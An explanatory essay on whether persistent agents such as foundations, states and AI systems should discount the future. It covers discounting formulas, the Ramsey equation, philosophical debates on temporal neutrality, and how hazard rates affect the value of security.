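# Should long-lived agents discount the distant future, and does patience make them prefer stability?

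## What discounting is, and what stability can mean

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. Governments discount when they compare the price of a flood barrier with the damage it will prevent over a century. Households do it when they choose between spending and saving, and programmers build a discount into the reward that a learning system maximises. Economists call these decisions intertemporal choices because their costs and benefits come at different times.

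The choice of discount matters most to a persistent agent, one that expects to keep making choices and receiving outcomes over very many periods. Examples are universities, foundations and states, and an artificial system with no planned end would also qualify. Nearly everything that will happen to such an agent is far in the future, so a small change in the discount can reverse what it decides to do today.

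People often conclude that an agent with a long future will be patient, and that a patient agent will want stable, cooperative relations with others. Whether that is right depends partly on what "discounting" and "stability" mean. An agent may discount later benefits, or care less about them, for several different reasons, and "stability" can describe an agent's safety, its plans or its relations with others.

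### The discounted sum

The standard formula comes from a five-page article that the American economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Suppose an agent will receive a benefit u₀ now, u₁ one period from now, u₂ after two periods, and so on. Its value for the whole stream is

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

Here δ is the discount factor, the weight on a benefit one period ahead relative to the same benefit now. It usually lies between 0 and 1, and patience means having a δ close to 1. The discount rate, ρ, measures the speed at which the weights fall. With one step per period the conversion is

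δ = 1/(1 + ρ), or ρ = 1/δ − 1.

In continuous time, the relation between discount factor and rate becomes δ = e^(−ρ), or ρ = −ln δ. For small rates the discrete and continuous versions nearly agree: a factor of 0.99 corresponds to a rate of 1.01% in the discrete version and 1.005% in the continuous one. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) applies the continuous version to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, where the discount factor is written γ. The notation is easy to misread because many economists use δ for a rate.

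*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts that Samuelson himself called it arbitrary to assume that people maximise such a sum, and denied that the sum had any connection to welfare. Economists adopted his model anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled the formula for compound interest. It has a single number in place of the four influences that the Scottish economist John Rae had used to explain saving a century earlier: concern for one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasures.

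The discount factor δ can be converted into an effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ), which is the value of receiving one unit of benefit every period for ever. If S = 1 + δ + δ² + … is the sum of the weights, then multiplying by δ removes the first term, so δS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − δ). An agent with δ = 0.99 therefore values an endless stream of benefit as much as 100 periods of the same benefit without discounting.

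| Discount factor δ | Discount rate per period | Effective horizon (periods) | Weight on an outcome 100 periods away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 1.01% | 100 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 0.90 |

Periods beyond the horizon still carry weight. With δ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight falls after the hundredth period. When δ is near 1, small changes in it also greatly affect the weight on distant outcomes. Raising δ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the weight on an outcome 1,000 periods away from about 0.00004 to 0.37.

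A discount factor is meaningless without the length of the period it applies to. An agent with a factor of 0.999 per year is very patient, but the same factor per day compounds to about 0.69 per year, an annual discount rate of roughly 44%.

### Four reasons to give a later benefit less weight

Frederick and colleagues distinguish time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a future consequence, from time preference, which is the preference for having utility (here, well-being) now rather than later. For example, a foundation that chooses £1,000 now over £1,000 in ten years could have any of four reasons for doing so.

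- Pure time preference: the foundation cares less about the later benefit only because it is later, with its size and probability the same.
- The chance of not receiving it: the donor may default, or the foundation may have closed by then.
- The return on resources in hand: at 4% a year, £1,000 grows to about £1,480 in ten years, so the later £1,000 is simply the smaller offer.
- Greater future wealth: if the foundation expects to be much richer in ten years, an extra £1,000 will do less for it then.

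Changing the offer helps to tell these reasons apart. A credible guarantee of payment and survival removes the second reason. The third applies only if the recipient can invest the benefit, so it doesn't apply to a year of good health. The fourth doesn't apply if the recipient will be no richer than today. Only a preference that remains after all these changes is pure time preference.

Experiments rarely separate pure time preference so cleanly from other reasons for wanting money sooner. In a 1989 study by Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil, which Frederick and colleagues examine closely, respondents named the later sum they would value as much as an immediate one. Their answers implied annual discount rates of 9% to 60%. But in the study's scenario, the institute that owed them the money was "temporarily short of funds", and they had lived through three-digit inflation. They could also have earned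 interest on an immediate payment or expected to be better off later. Frederick and colleagues think controlling for all this might leave no pure time preference.

Uncertainty about payment can by itself substantially change people's choices between money now and money later. In an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma (1995), described in the same review, 82% of one group chose 100 florins immediately over 110 in a month. When a second group chose between a 50% chance of each sum, with the same delay, only 39% preferred the immediate one. A plausible explanation is that immediate money appealed largely because it was certain, though the experiment cannot show how much certainty contributed.

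Growth in the reward causes a similar difficulty. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, an agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and take it when the two rates are equal. An observer who sees the agent stop waiting therefore cannot tell, from that choice alone, whether the agent discounts heavily or expects the reward to grow slowly.

### Discounting goods without discounting well-being

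An agent can give well-being at every date the same weight and still discount money, food or equipment. The reason is the fourth on the list, and economists express it with the Ramsey equation:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on goods, ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as the recipient grows richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of the next unit if η = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2.

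To derive the discount rate, suppose the agent gives up k units of consumption now to gain one unit at time t. The loss in well-being is k times the value of an extra unit today. The gain is the value of an extra unit at time t, multiplied by e^(−ρt) for pure time preference. If consumption grows at the rate g, an extra unit at time t is worth e^(−ηgt) as much as one today. The agent breaks even when k = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t), so it discounts consumption at the rate ρ + ηg. If ρ is zero, the rate is ηg, which is positive whenever consumption grows. If the agent instead expects to become poorer, g and ηg are negative, and a unit of consumption later is worth more than a unit now.

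HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for appraising British public projects, sets a standard rate of 3.5%. This is the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1.0% for catastrophic risk and 1.0 × 2.0% for rising wealth. For projects that run beyond fifty years, appraisers must repeat the calculation without pure time preference, which lowers the starting rate only to 3.0%. The Treasury discounts effects on health and life at 1.5%, because an additional year of life does not lose value as incomes rise.

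The wealth term can also explain most of a disagreement that seems to be about patience. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, gives the figures behind two well-known analyses of climate policy. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review used ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, for a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus in 2008 used ρ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, for a rate of 5%. Damage a century away keeps about a quarter of its weight at Stern's rate and less than 1% at Nordhaus's. Pure time preference accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the rates, and the wealth term accounts for the other 2.7. Greaves also cites a 2005 French government report that set ρ at zero and still arrived at a rate of 4%.

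Each of these parameters is open to dispute. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for HM Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) would keep ρ at 0.5%, raise η to 1.25 and lower g to 1.5%. They then subtract 0.5% for possible rare economic disasters, which gives 1.875%. After comparing that figure with bond yields and other evidence, they settle on 2% and add 1% for the risk of a typical project. These are recommendations, not Treasury policy. They would also abolish the separate rate for health. Appraisers would instead put a money value on health and let it rise over time. If it rises by 2% a year, the results barely change. The same judgement about wealth can therefore enter through the discount rate or the value of the benefit, as long as appraisers don't count it twice.

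The return on investment, the third reason in the list, gives another possible value for r. Greaves shows that it equals the Ramsey value if society is already saving the right amount, and that otherwise the two values apply to different comparisons. Suppose the Ramsey equation gives 3%, a proposed project returns 4%, and other projects that still need funding would return 6%. Funding the proposed project is better than consuming the money now, but funding one of the others is better still. Even a perfectly patient agent would turn down the 4% project if it could fund a 6% one instead, so an observer could not tell from the refusal whether the agent was impatient.

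### Long life, patience and long tasks

The hazard rate is the chance per period that an agent, or the benefit it is waiting for, ceases to exist. An agent with a long life expectancy has a low hazard rate, which weakens the second of the four reasons for discounting but not the other three. Many models include the chance of survival in the discount factor δ, so an agent that is more likely to survive has a higher δ even if its attitude to time is the same.

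The risk of dying seems to explain little of why people discount the future. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those researchers observe in people and animals. When the American armed forces were shrinking, they offered more than 60,000 members a choice between a lump sum and yearly payments. One group could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. Warner and Pleeter (2001), as reported by Frederick and colleagues, calculated that the two options were generally equal at a discount rate of 17.5%, when the interest rate was 7%. Over half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. Inflation would have eroded the yearly payments, and some people may have needed cash, so the 17.5% rate does not measure impatience alone. But fear of dying within eighteen years cannot plausibly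 account for a rate that high.

An agent can also be patient about benefits it will not live to see, as a dying parent is when she saves for her children. Designers can make the gap between an artificial system's lifespan and its patience as wide as they like, because the discount factor in reinforcement learning is mostly a setting that engineers choose for computational convenience. For example, a program could run for decades with an effective horizon of ten steps.

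Being able to complete long tasks is also different from caring about the distant future. A builder may spend three years on a house and care about little beyond the next monthly payment. An AI agent's context window is the amount of material it can take into account at once. A larger window helps the agent keep track of a long task, but the agent's objective determines how much weight it gives to the result. Tannira and Bettencourt mix these two properties when they describe enlarging the window as a way of reducing discounting.

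### Three senses of stability

Security means a low hazard rate, so the agent and whatever it is waiting for will probably still be there next period. States with defensible borders and foundations with large endowments are secure in this sense.

An agent is time-consistent if a plan it chooses now will still be its preferred plan later, provided it learns nothing new. In the discounted-utility model, this follows from applying the same discount rate at every date, as Frederick and colleagues explain. If the rate falls with delay, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting, the agent may later prefer a different plan. Time consistency does not depend on the size of the rate, so an agent with a discount factor of δ = 0.1 can be time-consistent even though it cares about almost nothing beyond the next few periods.

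A stable arrangement is a pattern of cooperation that no party gains by leaving, given how the others would respond. For example, two fishing fleets may each respect a quota because each expects the other to abandon it after a violation. This kind of stability depends on both fleets, so one patient fleet cannot create it alone.

The argument has two steps: long life makes agents patient, and patience makes them prefer stability. Rae gave an early version of the first step in 1834. He observed that people in safe occupations and healthy countries tend to be frugal, whereas "sailors and soldiers are prodigals". His comparison concerns the hazard rate, so it supports the first step only to the extent that agents discount the future because of hazard.

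Some recent evidence for the second step comes from language models. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested agents built on such models in a donation game with no fixed end, in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to give another player a larger benefit. It compared discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, with five runs at each of the two lower settings. For most models, the share of cooperative choices rose with the discount factor, especially for models designed for reasoning. This result concerns stable arrangements, not security or time consistency. It also comes from a game in which mutual giving is the obvious way to gain in the long run, whereas many real dealings give a patient party other ways to gain, such as holding out for better terms. The senses of stability can also conflict. A state that puts its own security first may disarm or absorb a neighbour, and so destroy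 the arrangement that had kept the peace between them.

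## Arguments for and against giving later outcomes full weight

Pure time preference is the most disputed reason for giving later benefits less weight, and many philosophers doubt that anything could justify it. They hold that the date of a benefit is no reason to weigh it more or less, a view called temporal neutrality. A persistent agent that accepts this view sets its rate of pure time preference, ρ, to zero and cares as much about its well-being in a thousand years as about its well-being tomorrow.

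Early critics treated pure time preference as a mistake of perception. Podgorski's *Rationality and Time Bias* recounts how Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, compares people who overrate near pleasures with people who think nearby objects are larger. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty", and Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928, blamed a weakness of the imagination. But an agent may know exactly how good a later experience will be and still care less about it, and neutralists need an argument that applies to that agent too.

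### The argument for neutrality

Suppose an agent can have one good day now or two equally good days in thirty years, and is certain to be there to enjoy them. The argument for choosing the two later days has three premises.

- The same agent receives the benefit either way.
- A difference in date is not in itself a reason to prefer one benefit to another.
- A rational agent's preferences do not depend on differences that give it no reason.

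If later outcomes get full weight, a good day counts the same whenever it comes, so two good days are better than one. When the same agent makes the sacrifice and receives the return, there is no question of fairness.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. John Rawls, who rejected Sidgwick's utilitarianism, agreed. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, describes this as a rare point of agreement between leading Kantian and utilitarian philosophers. Rawls still let an agent consider that near benefits are more certain and that what it is able to enjoy may change. Sidgwick also believed that neutrality about time was common sense, but Scheffler thinks he was almost certainly wrong, because most people have strong preferences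 that conflict with it.

The philosopher Meghan Sullivan uses two principles against time bias, according to *Time Biases*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One is the premise about differences that give no reason. The other is that a rational agent wants her life to go as well as possible from now on. An agent who chooses one good day over two violates the second principle, because she knowingly ends up with less. In *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, Latham (2023) calls this kind of objection an "upshot argument", meaning one that appeals to the harm a preference can do to the agent who has it.

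Podgorski finds the appeal to bad results weaker than it looks. An artist who gives up comfort for her work is not irrational, so rationality cannot require people always to prefer what is best for themselves. It may require only some concern for one's own good, but an agent can have that concern and also care about when things happen, just as the artist also cares about art. To rule this out, the neutralist has to show that caring about when things happen is arbitrary, which the premise about differences that give no reason was meant to show.

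If that premise is sound, it applies to the past as well. Many philosophers object to a preference for near pleasures but see nothing wrong with wanting one's pains to be over. Greene and Sullivan argue in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that this combination is untenable and that anyone who rejects the bias toward the near should be completely neutral about time. On their view, it is a mistake to prefer having had ten hours of pain yesterday to having one hour tomorrow. Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt the argument. The issue matters less for planning, though, because a decision can change only the future.

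### Concern for oneself and concern for everyone

Ramsey asked how much a nation should save. The people who save and the people who benefit are mostly different, so the premise of a single recipient is false in this case. Neutrality between generations instead needs the moral premise that equal benefits count equally, whoever receives them.

A person can give equal weight to all times in her own life without giving equal weight to different people's lives. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, observes that many people reject self-interest as a guide when it conflicts with morality, but that most of them still agree that nobody should care less about a part of her own future simply because it is further off. For example, they think it foolish to postpone a pain if the delay will make it much worse.

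In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen explores a possible reason to treat generations unequally. (Delta, like ρ here, is a rate of pure time preference.) People have closer family ties to their children than to remote descendants. If those ties justify greater concern, the present generation may discount the well-being of later ones even when everything else is equal. Time matters in this argument only because family ties weaken with each generation, so the argument gives a single long-lived agent no reason to discount its own future.

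Sung argues in *Time Bias and Altruism* that people morally ought to care more about the present condition of others than about their own condition in the distant future, and that they should therefore give up some of their later well-being to relieve suffering now.

Many persistent agents exist to benefit others, and an agent's own long life does not determine how much weight it should give to later benefits. A foundation that pays for scholarships is the same agent in 2026 and 2126, but its scholars are different people. Their benefits count equally only if the foundation should be impartial between them. A foundation that favours living applicants over unborn ones may be unfair, but it is not necessarily reasoning wrongly about time.

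### Whether a date can be a reason

To test whether dates matter in themselves, Podgorski imagines Garfield, a character who hates pain on Mondays. Pain feels the same to Garfield every day, yet he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday than with anaesthetic on Monday. Derek Parfit, who devised a similar example, thought such preferences were among the clearest cases of irrationality. If the fact that a pain falls on a Monday is no reason to give it more weight, it is hard to see why the fact that it comes sooner should be.

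Garfield's hatred of Mondays concerns fixed dates, whereas impatience concerns how far away a benefit is at the moment of choice. Podgorski thinks the charge of arbitrariness is about equally strong against both preferences. People may find impatience less strange because it is familiar, but familiarity does not justify it.

In *Sooner the Better*, the philosopher Bradley Saad gives a rare argument that an event's date affects its value. On the growing block theory of time, the past and present exist but the future does not, and an event remains part of reality forever once it has happened. An earlier pleasure will therefore have existed longer than a later one, and Saad proposes that longer existence adds value. Podgorski replies that this confuses how long an event exists with how long it goes on. A two-hour concert may contain more pleasure than a one-hour concert, but a concert from the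 last century does not contain more pleasure than an equally good one from last week, because no pleasure is added after the concert ends.

Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, challenges the premise differently, doubting that anyone can cleanly separate the passing of time from what comes with it. As a young man he drove a car so unreliable that he never filled the tank, and his age now affects how he values a new roof or solar panels in much the same way. He suggests that if we set aside ageing, a limited lifespan and changing tastes, we may be left with the preferences of an ideal observer outside time, which real people may not recognise as their own.

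A neutralist can answer that the size or probability of the benefit changes in each of these examples, and neutrality allows for both kinds of change. Callender's point also has less force for agents that do not age. A university, for example, has no typical lifespan and will need a sound roof in 2126 as much as it does today.

### Whether preferences need reasons

The most direct defence of discounting is to deny that basic preferences need reasons. David Hume held that reason can correct a false belief or a badly chosen means to an end, but cannot condemn the end itself. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "even my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater", which is what a person with pure time preference does. Although his theory permits this preference, Hume did not admire it. According to Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, he traced it to a deficiency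 in how people think about the future.

Some recent philosophers are also permissive, though not all of them go as far as Hume. Sharon Street (2009) defends a broadly Humean view. Lowry and Peterson (2011) accept that there are reasons for some preferences, but think that others have neutral grounds, which count neither for nor against them, and that a rational agent may have these preferences too. Callender agrees, and gives the example of choosing between opera tickets that differ only in whether they are for this month or next. Someone who feels like going this month is not irrational to do so.

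Podgorski points out that a common theory of well-being also permits preferences like Garfield's. If it is good for people to get what they want, then Garfield's wish to avoid pain on Mondays makes pain on Tuesdays better for him than pain on Mondays. He then has a reason to prefer Tuesday pain, but only because he has that wish.

Each of these views rules out some sets of preferences. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples is inconsistent, and a Humean can criticise her for it. Discounting at a constant rate involves no such inconsistency, so this kind of criticism does not apply to it.

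Parfit replied that Garfield's irrationality is more obvious than any general theory of reasons, so a theory that implies Garfield is not irrational must be wrong. This reply will persuade only people who are very sure that Garfield is irrational. It is also weaker against an ordinary discounter, who wants her holiday sooner and does not seem irrational to most people.

The opera example gives discounting less support than it seems to, because the person who goes this month loses nothing by going early. A discounter will accept less in order to have it sooner. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 per year, she prefers one good day now to two good days in seven years, since 2 × 0.9⁷ is about 0.96. Someone who used dates only to break ties would wait for next month's opera as soon as that ticket came with a better seat. Even if it is permissible to break ties by date, it doesn't follow that it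 is permissible to accept a worse outcome because it comes sooner, so a defence of discounting needs the stronger Humean claim.

Even if that claim is true, it does not determine the discount rate. An agent may discount well-being at 5% a year, at zero or at a negative rate, and none of these is more rational than the others. The Humean view therefore rebuts the argument that a persistent agent must be patient, but it gives the agent no reason to be impatient.

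### Weaker ties to a later self

Parfit also gave the best-known defence of something close to time discounting, which weakens the premise that the same agent receives both benefits. He distinguished two relations between a person now and the same person later. Psychological connectedness is the number of direct links between them, such as memories, lasting beliefs and traits, or an intention and the later act that fulfils it. Continuity requires only an unbroken chain in which each stage has strong links to the next. A woman of eighty who remembers little of her life at twenty and shares few of her earlier aims is still continuous with her younger self, but only weakly connected to her.

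Parfit thought that psychological continuity and connectedness both give people special reason to care about their own future. Unlike continuity, connectedness comes in degrees, and it usually weakens over time. He concluded that a person can rationally care less about her more distant future because one of her reasons to care about it is weaker.

Podgorski objects that psychological connectedness is only loosely related to distance in time. A student who expects to go through an intense political phase and then return to her present views may be more closely connected to herself in ten years than to herself in two. Under Parfit's principle, she should then give more weight to her well-being at the later date. It is also unclear why a weaker connection should make well-being matter less. Few people would accept more suffering for strangers because those strangers had different beliefs, and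 Podgorski sees no obvious reason to treat a later self with different beliefs any worse.

Ahmed's objection concerns the pattern of discounting that results. Suppose a person, Alice, weights her well-being in T days by Conn(T), the share of her present mental states that will still connect her to herself then. For one unit of well-being at time T₂, she would accept the following number of units at the earlier time T₁:

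V(T₁, T₂) = Conn(T₂)/Conn(T₁)

In Ahmed's example, Alice loses half of her remaining memory links and a fifth of her remaining character traits each day. Both kinds of link count equally, so Conn(1) = (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65. The same calculation gives about 0.45 for the second day and 0.32 for the third. A one-day delay has a discount value of 0.68 if it starts tomorrow and 0.72 if it starts the day after. Alice is more impatient about near delays because her memory links disappear faster, so the more durable character links make up a growing share of what is left.

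This pattern allows someone to trade with Alice until she is worse off. Ahmed exaggerates the numbers to show how:

1. On Monday, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. A unit on Thursday is worth 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday to her, so she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. She now expects 40 and 90.
2. On Tuesday, Wednesday is close and a unit on Thursday is worth only 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday. She gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday.

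She ends with 50 units on each day, having lost ten units from each through trades she wanted to make. Ahmed concludes that Parfit's argument supports a form of discounting that is plausibly irrational.

The problem would not arise if all of Alice's links decayed at the same rate. She could also avoid it by becoming more patient with age in exactly the right way, but Ahmed sees nothing in Parfit's theory to justify that. Callender doubts that being exploitable proves a person irrational. The trader would have to know when the person's preferences were going to change and what prices she would accept, and people seldom meet such traders. Ahmed's result is therefore better evidence that Parfit's kind of discounting can lose a person money than that weaker connections don't justify weaker concern.

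The weight on very distant outcomes matters more for a persistent agent. Ahmed considers a version of Parfit's view that gives continuity its own weight, λ. Alice's concern for her well-being at time T is then (1 − λ)Conn(T) + λ for as long as she remains continuous with her present self. Conn(T) is the degree of psychological connectedness between her present self and her self at T. If λ = 0.3, the weight falls as her memories and traits disappear, but never below 0.3. With an ordinary discount factor, it would keep falling towards zero. An agent could therefore accept Parfit's defence of discounting and still care a great deal about the very distant future.

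### Institutions and changing aims

Ahmed notes that his argument applies to anything whose parts turn over at different rates, which includes most institutions. For example, half of a university's staff might have short contracts, with 30% of them leaving each year, while only 5% of the permanent half leave. If the university weighted its future by the share of present staff who will still be there, that weight would fall by 17.5% in the first year but by only about 6% in the eleventh. Like Alice, the university would be most impatient about the near future.

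An institution, though, probably should not care about its future in this way. Because a hospital exists to treat the sick, it has as much reason to treat them in sixty years, when all of its present staff will have gone, as it has now. A cooperative is different because it exists for its members, but its later members will be other people. How much weight they should have is a question of fairness between people, and the cooperative's ties to its own past do not determine the answer.

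A possible change of aims gives a stronger reason to discount. Suppose a foundation cares only about preventing malaria, and each year there is a 2% chance that its trustees will permanently turn to some other cause. The chance that it will still fund malaria work in fifty years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. It should therefore give money it will control in fifty years about 36% of the weight it would if its aims were sure to last. But it has no reason to discount the prevention itself. If it could buy a guarantee today that children would receive malaria vaccines in fifty years, a later change of aims would not reduce the value of that guarantee.

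This is a discount for the chance that the money will not produce the result, so it is compatible with neutrality. It can still make a patient foundation spend quickly or bind its later trustees.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a case in which the later self's own well-being is at stake. A twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years, very probably happy ones, but would erase her memories and radically change her character and values. McMahan thinks most people would doubt that accepting the treatment is rational, and he attributes this doubt to her weak connection to her later self.

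Podgorski suspects that most people would accept if they were sure they would survive as the same person. He adds that those who refuse may simply dislike a life in two unrelated parts. That dislike would be a judgement about the shape of the whole life and would not justify giving less weight to each later year. Giving well-being equal weight whenever it occurs also leaves open how much to care about the success of aims one does not yet have.

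### Whether the success of patient agents supports patience

Another argument for patience is that patient agents come to own more. Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if people differ in pure time preference, society will eventually divide into thrifty people who have all they want and improvident people at subsistence level. In a 1980 model by the economist Robert Becker, households cannot borrow against future wages, and the most patient household owns all the capital in the long run. *Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2011) cites a model of wealth accumulation by Lawrence Blume and David Easley (1992), in which selection favoured patience so strongly that patient investors did better than well-informed ones.

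For example, two heirs receive equal fortunes and earn the same return. For both of them, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra pound, so each does best by her own standard if she keeps a fraction δ of her wealth each year and spends the rest. If δ is 0.99 for one heir and 0.95 for the other, the ratio of the patient heir's fortune to the other's grows by a factor of 0.99/0.95 each year, whatever the return. After a century the patient heir is about 62 times as rich as the other.

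The patient heir also spends less than the other heir in each of roughly the first forty years. Both had the same options, and each chose the stream of spending she preferred, so neither would want to swap plans. Citing their fortunes after a century as proof that the patient heir chose better assumes that later years deserve more weight than the other heir gives them. The comparison does support the prediction that, in a world of such heirs, patient people will eventually control most of the wealth.

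### When selection favours impatience

The two heirs invest alone, so nobody reacts to how patient they are. Levine and colleagues show that selection can favour impatience when other people do react. In their model, farmers invest wheat to grow more wheat. Some farmers meet a sheriff, who invests wheat in the means of punishment and demands a payment. A farmer who refuses is punished one period later, so she discounts the punishment. She pays only if the demand is at most her discount factor δ times the harm the punishment would do her. The threat therefore works less well on impatient farmers, and a sheriff who knows a farmer is impatient demands less from her.

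Impatience also makes a farmer invest too little in her crop. When output rises with the square root of investment, a farmer with δ = 0.5 earns a quarter less from her investment than a fully patient farmer, but a sheriff demands three-quarters less from her. If punishment destroys only slightly more than the same investment would produce in farming, her type leaves more offspring than the fully patient type whenever sheriffs make up more than about a sixth of the population. More destructive punishment lowers that threshold.

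In the model, an impatient farmer's children benefit from her impatience, but she does not. The children inherit it, and sheriffs, who know this, demand less from them. Others can observe how a farmer behaved only at the end of her life, so a patient farmer has no motive to pretend to be impatient.

If farmers gain enough from dealing with sheriffs, the population can settle into a stable state in which some or all farmers are less than fully patient. Sheriffs meanwhile evolve towards full patience, because a patient sheriff invests more in threats and collects larger payments. Average fitness would instead be highest if farmers were fully patient and sheriffs were so impatient that they invested nothing in punishment.

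Impatience loses its advantage if punishment follows in the same period as the refusal, or if sheriffs must choose both their investment and their demand before they know how patient the farmer is. The model is a counterexample to the claim that selection must favour patience, but it includes no estimate of how often real conditions favour impatience.

### Evolved discount rates

Collins, in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, summarises Alan Rogers's influential attempt to calculate the discount rate that natural selection should have produced in humans. Rogers considers a transfer from a mother to her daughter when the daughter reaches the mother's current age. Mother and daughter are related by one half, so in a population of constant size a benefit one generation later should count for half as much. Over a generation of about thirty years, that is a rate of slightly more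 than 2% a year, close to Rogers's own figure of about 2% for the long-term interest rate. Measured discount rates are typically above 10%.

Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes disputed Rogers's calculation. Collins reports that they objected to his treating all offspring as identical, since offspring differ with age. They also objected that he considered a transfer at only one age, when mothers could help their daughters at many ages. The result also depends on the risk of death at each age. Robson and Szentes concluded that the analysis does not imply any particular rate of time preference.

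Even an undisputed figure would not establish how much an agent should care about the future. Rogers's calculation concerns how well a mother's genes spread, which need not be what she wants. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes an evolutionary explanation of near bias as the final piece of the neutralists' case against it. If people prefer near benefits because that preference helped their ancestors reproduce, the fact that it comes naturally is poor evidence that it is reasonable.

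The same caution applies to patience. In Levine and colleagues' model, patience spreads among sheriffs because it makes their threats more profitable. This is no evidence that sheriffs are right to care about the future.

The wealth that patience can bring matters to an agent that already wants something in the distant future. A foundation that hopes to fund a cure in 2126 will need money then, and saving patiently is one way to have it, unless others can exploit that patience to extract more from the foundation. An agent that cares only about the next decade has no use for money in 2126, however rich its patient neighbours become.

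## The chance of not surviving, and what security is worth

If a foundation that hopes to fund a cure in 2126 might close before then, the money it will control in that year is worth less to it today, even if it has no pure time preference. How much less depends on its hazard rate. The hazard rate also affects how much an agent should give up to become safer, an amount that differs enormously between patient and impatient agents.

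### Adding survival to the discount factor

Suppose an agent receives a benefit of 1 in every period for as long as it survives, and let h be its hazard rate. The first benefit comes now. The agent has a chance of 1 − h of surviving to receive the second, so it multiplies that benefit by 1 − h as well as by its discount factor δ. To receive the third it must survive twice, so it multiplies by δ(1 − h) twice, and so on. The whole stream is worth

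V = 1 + δ(1 − h) + δ²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − δ(1 − h))

A hazard of h per period effectively lowers the discount factor from δ to δ(1 − h). With δ = 0.99 and a hazard of 1% per period, the combined factor is 0.9801, and the effective horizon shrinks from 100 periods to about 50.

Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, brought this adjustment into the theory of saving. In the version Milevsky (2011) gives in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, a consumer maximises a discounted sum of utility over the time she is alive. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, points out that survival and time preference enter this sum in the same way, so an outside observer sees only the combined rate, which is ρ + h in continuous time.

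For example, an agent with ρ = 1% and h = 4% discounts at 5% a year, and so does an agent with ρ = 4% and h = 1%. Both value a steady benefit of 1 a year at 1/0.05 = 20. We could tell them apart by offering to remove the hazard, which would raise the value of the stream to 100 for the agent with ρ = 1%, but only to 25 for the agent with ρ = 4%.

The hazard can be the loss of the benefit rather than the agent's own death. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may arrive and eat them all. The blackbird will survive either way, but it should still discount the berries at the rate at which crows tend to arrive. The risk that someone will break a promise has the same effect. When several independent hazards threaten the same benefit, the chances of escaping each one multiply, so hazards of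 1% and 2% combine to almost 3%.

Reinforcement learning uses the same arithmetic. As Tannira and Bettencourt explain, researchers often interpret the discount factor γ as the chance that the interaction will continue for another step. A system with γ = 0.99 therefore acts as if it had a 1% chance of stopping at every step, even if nothing threatens it. Designers who also want to represent a real hazard, such as shutdown, must avoid counting it twice.

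A hazard lowers the value of the stream, but it need not make an agent save less. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* uses a version of Yaari's model in which the risk of death is the only reason to discount, and assumes that people can buy annuities at actuarially fair prices, where the price equals the expected payment. Suppose the interest rate is zero and each buyer has a 1% chance of dying within the year. The seller keeps the money of those who die, so it can pay each survivor £101.01 for every £100 invested. The extra £1.01 exactly offsets the buyer's chance of dying before she can collect, so she can divide her spending between this year and next as if she were certain to survive. The annuity doesn't make her any safer, though, and she would still pay to lower the hazard.

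### What a lower hazard is worth

Suppose an agent can permanently cut its hazard rate from 1% to 0.1% per period. The table gives the value of a steady benefit of 1 before and after the cut. The last column shows the largest share of every benefit, including the first, that the agent would give up for the cut.

| Discount factor δ | Value at h = 1% | Value at h = 0.1% | Gain | Largest share it would give up |
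|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 0.74 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 40.7 | 45% |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The agent with δ = 0.99 gains about 55 times as much as the agent with δ = 0.9. Both become safer by the same amount, but most of the extra periods come so late that the impatient agent gives them almost no weight. An agent with no time preference (δ = 1) counts the periods it can expect to receive, which rise from 100 to 1,000.

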